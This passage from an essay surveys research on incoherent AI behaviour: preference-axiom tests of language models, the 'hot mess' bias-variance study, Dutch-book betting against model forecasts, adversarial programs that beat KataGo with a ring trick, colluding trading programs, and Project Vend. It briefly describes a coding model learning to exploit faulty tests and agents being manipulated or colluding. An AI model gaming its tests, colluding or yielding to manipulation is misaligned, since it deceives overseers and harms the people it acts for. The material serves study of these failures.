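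These results don't contradict those of Ge and colleagues, who also found that larger models tended to be more like both people and the payoff maximizer. The models in the older study came out before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. Making a model larger seems to have helped it imitate people, including their inconsistencies, and training in mathematics then seems to have replaced some of the imitation with calculation. A simple instruction had much less effect. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, the models' answers became only modestly more rational.

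Buchanan and Foster's study of investment choices also tested how well 12 models satisfied several axioms. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers used reversed versions of the questions to correct for a preference for one position on the list. After this correction, all 12 models favored any investment with both a higher return and a lower risk. Their choices were almost always transitive, with scores between 0.86 and 1. Every model was averse to risk, though the degree of aversion varied nearly fourfold.

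The models did much worse in two other tests. When the two options were identical, nine of the 12 models strongly favored one of the labels, usually the first. Both labels lead to the same investment, so this mistake doesn't affect the return, and training creates no pressure to remove it.

Adding a third investment worse than the other two also changed how strongly models preferred one of those two over the other, although under expected utility theory it should make no difference. Scores for this ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12. A model would score 0.12 if the third investment changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Even so, the ranking of the original two usually stayed the same, so the change mattered mainly when the model had almost no preference between them. A person who delegates many close decisions to such a model could still end up worse off. Reasoning models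 may do better, but Buchanan and Foster did not test any.

On the whole, the models seem to have lost the errors that do a lot of harm and are easy to recognize, and kept some that do little harm or depend on the wording. This is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about incoherence that people can foresee. The support is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers predicted several of the remaining errors, such as the preference for the first option, and found them in capable models.

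### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He noted that people, apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth, constantly undermine their own goals. Pursuing only one goal is also a very strict condition, and he expected it to become harder to meet as a system grew more complex.

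Sohl-Dickstein asked 11 scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explained their behavior. Within each category, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the scientists disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein admitted that they might have ranked a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because a crow's plans are harder to understand.

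He observed that the scientists judged living things much more coherent than AI models of the same intelligence. He suggested that evolution may be the reason, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. He thought the same might be true of institutions, and proposed checking whether those that have lasted longer are more coherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

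error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and it is high when the model consistently pursues the wrong goal. Variance measures how much the model's answers differ between attempts, and it is high when the model fails in a different way each time. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The same was true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

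Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose noisily with size. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

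Error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Here are some invented figures:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Large model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The large model has a quarter of the error and varies less than half as much, but it scores worse on coherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, makes the same point using a model with almost no error. It adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

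In the discussion below the post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligence. They still thought it mattered whether a model's remaining failures were consistent, because a model that fails differently each time is less likely to pursue a harmful plan to the end. They also pointed out that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how much of it is bias and how much is variance. The split is therefore a poor test of whether training removes incoherence, because a score that counts only total error doesn't favor removing one kind before the other.

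Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that most of the usual measures of consistency showed the opposite trend from error-incoherence. This reanalysis, their own results and Potash's make it unlikely that better models are generally becoming less coherent. But the evidence is less settled for preferences than for beliefs. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a single utility function fitted larger models' choices better, and a 2026 study in which models at every level of ability often failed to choose an improved version of an option they had already preferred.

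Hägele and colleagues think their tests included little error from badly chosen goals, because each task had a clear right answer. If designers reward the wrong thing, training can reduce variance and leave the model reliably doing what they rewarded. For example, a programming model graded only on whether its software passes faulty tests may learn to exploit the faults every time. The hot mess results give no reason to expect that kind of error to shrink as models improve.

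## Who exploits an incoherent AI system

A trader who finds a wrong price makes money by trading against it, and her trades correct the price without changing anyone's mind. An AI system's answers don't form a price that outsiders can correct by trading, so somebody has to change the system or adjust its answers before anyone uses them.

During training, the scoring program penalizes the errors it measures, and developers pay testers to look for others. After release, anyone who stands to gain can look for them, such as a customer who wants a discount, a fraudster or a rival company. But most released models keep the same parameters until the developer replaces them, so they don't learn from being exploited. The people Chu and Chu used as money pumps stopped reversing their preferences after about three rounds. A released model may adjust to the trick during a conversation, but it usually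 starts the next one with no record of it, so the flaw lasts until the developer hears about it and manages to fix it.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, played the bookmaker against 15 models. They showed each model a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four bins, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These bins combine into 14 events, such as "between zero and one standard deviation" or "anything except a large fall". They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

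The bookmaker can buy or sell a bet on any event at the model's stated probability. Let pᵢ be the probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative if he bets against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

profit in outcome j = sum over all events of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

A computer finds the stakes, totaling at most $1, that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem computers can solve exactly and quickly. By de Finetti's theorem, the resulting profit is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

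In one particularly incoherent case, three of the model's answers conflicted:

| Event | Stated probability | Bookmaker's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 standard deviations | 0.4000 | Buys |
| Return between 0 and 1 standard deviations | 0.3833 | Buys |
| Return between −1 and 1 standard deviations | 0.8167 | Sells |

The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on each of the first two events for 78.33 cents in total and sells the model a ticket on the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of his tickets pays him $1 and he owes the model $1. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way he keeps 3.34 cents from three tickets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

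The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. We could make these three coherent by raising the first two by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount. Any other way of making them coherent would change at least one of them by at least that much.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, and the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Better training could improve both, so this doesn't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate.

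In Andrews and Sarkar's further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, asking about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.0024 compared with asking about each stock separately. Part of the increase could come from having more questions to bet on. But when every set contained eight questions, the model was still less coherent on sets where some answers had to add up to another.

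Irrelevant remarks did more damage. The model became significantly less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The profit rose the most, roughly tenfold, when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so these errors were mostly not random. They almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once. The model can apparently make its forecasts consistent when it sees the related questions together, but people rarely ask for forecasts that way.

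Nobody could have collected any of these profits. A model's forecast isn't an offer to trade, so the bookmaker had no one to bet against. Arbitrageurs failed to correct Palm's share price because they could borrow so few shares, but here they would have had no market at all. A user who reads that a probability is 0.8167 can't tell that it conflicts with answers in other people's sessions. Even if the model did trade, it might lose nothing, like the incoherent trader who paid the same market prices as everyone else.

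### Adding a bookmaker to training

Andrews has proposed that developers take the bookmaker's role. They would invent decision problems, collect a model's answers and train it to reduce a penalty for inconsistency. For probabilities, the penalty is the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the model. For purchases, it is the difference between 1 and the critical cost efficiency index. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could produce test questions easily, and a second model could search for questions on which the first contradicts itself.

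A third penalty, based on Echenique and Saito's theorem, tests whether a model's choices between risky investments fit one set of beliefs and one utility function. Suppose a model twice divides money between tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
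| $15 | 60 cents | 30 cents | 20 | 10 |
| $150 | 30 cents | 60 cents | 100 | 200 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost $120 at the first prices, far more than the model's budget. But a risk-averse agent will buy more of the ticket that costs twice as much only if it thinks that ticket is at least twice as likely to pay. The first purchase therefore implies a belief that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies the opposite. Andrews knew of nobody who had tried this test on a language model.

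Each of these penalties comes from a theorem that covers everything the standard requires of a set of answers. A model with a penalty of zero therefore passes every other test of the same answers against that standard, though it could still fail on new questions.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models against a bookmaker and explained why pretraining can leave beliefs inconsistent. Suppose half of the texts about a claim come from people who accept it and half from people who reject it. Those who accept it use British spelling 80% of the time, and those who reject it use American spelling 80% of the time. A model that predicted these texts perfectly would give the claim a probability of 80% after a question in British spelling and 20% after the same question in American spelling. A bookmaker could use American spelling to buy a ticket from the model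 for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use British spelling in another conversation to sell it the same kind of ticket for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim was true.

More text or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. It correctly treats spelling as evidence of what the writer believed, but a user's spelling is no evidence of whether the claim is true. Predictions of what people will write can be accurate without being consistent with one another, as accurate probabilities about facts must be.

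Dragonevskiy first measured four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Within one question format, typical inconsistencies were below the limit Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. The larger conflicts appeared between formats, such as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. Betting on these conflicts earned an average of 15 cents per dollar staked against the smallest model and 6 cents against the largest. The largest model did worst on questions comparing the heights of two mountains or the lengths of two rivers, where its answers seemed uncertain.

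The training combined ordinary factual questions with a penalty equal to the bookmaker's profit from its best available bet. The bookmaker could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. In the first experiment, the training nearly eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but two of the four runs collapsed. A model can avoid losing to a bookmaker by giving every statement a probability of 50%, or by holding extreme beliefs that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth, and both kinds of collapse occurred.

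Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known and repeated the experiment with ten runs. The first three rows of this table give the bookmaker's profit per dollar staked.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with the bookmaker and accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| One statement in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
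| Chains such as "A is older than B, B is older than C" | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Correct answers to new factual questions | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The bookmaker never bet on chains during training, yet the models became more consistent on them in all ten runs. Training on facts alone had made them less consistent. In the earlier experiment, consistency did not clearly improve on another untrained pattern, statements joined by "and".

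The accuracy penalty accounts for some of the improvement. By itself it lowered the profit on negations to 0.118, but it did not help with conflicts between formats, which improved only with the bookmaker. A second family of models gave similar results. It also did well on a new wording of "not", though less well than on the wording used in training.

Scaling up was harder, and one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, although a few later runs with different settings did not. That model was already nearly certain of most of its answers before this training, so some of its apparent consistency may have been overconfidence. All the questions came from templates, and it isn't known whether the gains would carry over to ordinary conversation.

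Developers could also adjust the model's answers without changing the model, which is closer to what an arbitrageur does to a price. Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This made its answers about statements and their negations 8.5 percentage points more accurate. Its answers to reworded questions became 3.3 points less accurate, which can happen when making two answers agree moves the better one towards the worse.

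### Go programs that lose to bad players

Arbitrage should work much better in the board game Go than in forecasting. An opponent who finds a weakness wins the game, everybody can see the loss, and the developer can add the losing positions to the training data. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, was far better than any human by 2022.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. But the attacking program played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

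The adversarial program won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which should have made it practically unbeatable.

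This is a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison with chess programs, because he expects their apparent blunders to be good moves. An amateur who knows about the ring would be right that KataGo was blundering. Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo's training wasn't general enough for the comparison to apply, or that nobody had predicted this error before a computer search found it. But the second reply implies that a highly optimized system can have a large, simple flaw for years without anyone noticing. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the trick.

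KataGo's developers responded by starting about one in 1,200 of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly:

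- More practice with rings. A new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, this fell to 27% when it examined 65,536. The developer then added positions from this attack to the training, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at the higher setting.
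- Repeated rounds of attack and defense. After nine rounds, the defended program could usually beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of games at a setting of 512 positions per move. It did less well when the defender searched further.
- A different type of network. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a transformer, the design behind language models, but it lost to rings too.

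They also found a new trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. That rule almost never affects a normal game, so learning when it matters would rarely have helped KataGo in training.

Each repair stopped the attack that prompted it but not variations that a person could handle just as easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. In some cases the defenses increased the resources an attack required, so a lot more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

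KataGo has improved since then. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. In a 2026 match, the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, needed a two-stone head start and extra time to make the contest fair, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). But strength in normal play didn't protect the earlier networks, and neither did the transformer that Tseng and colleagues tried. Somebody would have to train a new attacker against the current network to learn whether the ring still works.

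### AI systems that trade with one another

Once AI systems trade with their own or their owners' money, one system could act as the missing arbitrageur by profiting from another's mistakes. But AI traders may find it more profitable to leave those mistakes uncorrected.

The finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading by simple reinforcement-learning programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The programs were given an asset's value and learned from experience how much of the asset to trade. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to trade less than competitors normally would and made higher profits.

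A simplified example shows why traders profit more by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and that the price rises by $1 for both of them with every 1,000 shares either of them buys.

| Shares each trader buys | Rise in price | Profit for each | Remaining error in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $4 |
| 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $6 |

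Both traders earn more if they both leave more of the error in place. But when each buys 3,000, either could raise her own profit to $20,250 by buying 4,500, so their restraint lasts only if something prevents her from doing that.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading programs can end up competing less. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to respond to signs of heavy trading by trading heavily themselves for a while, which punished any program that had traded heavily first. When there was more noise, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that traded heavily sometimes suffered a large loss through bad luck, then avoided heavy trading and never learned that it was profitable on average. All the programs shared this flaw, and it increased all their profits. A better trader could profit by competing harder, but the programs had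 nothing to gain by correcting one another.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues put language models into a classic experiment where human traders usually create a bubble. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value. Their strategies also varied less than people's, which could be dangerous in a market if they all make the same mistake.

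In other experiments, someone could exploit the models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, AI agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for businesses. The buying agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. This bias does harm, unlike a preference for the first of two identical investments, because it rewards sellers for being fast instead of good, and the fast sellers have no reason to correct it.

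Customers can also exploit an incoherent AI system. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, and the shop lost money. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.
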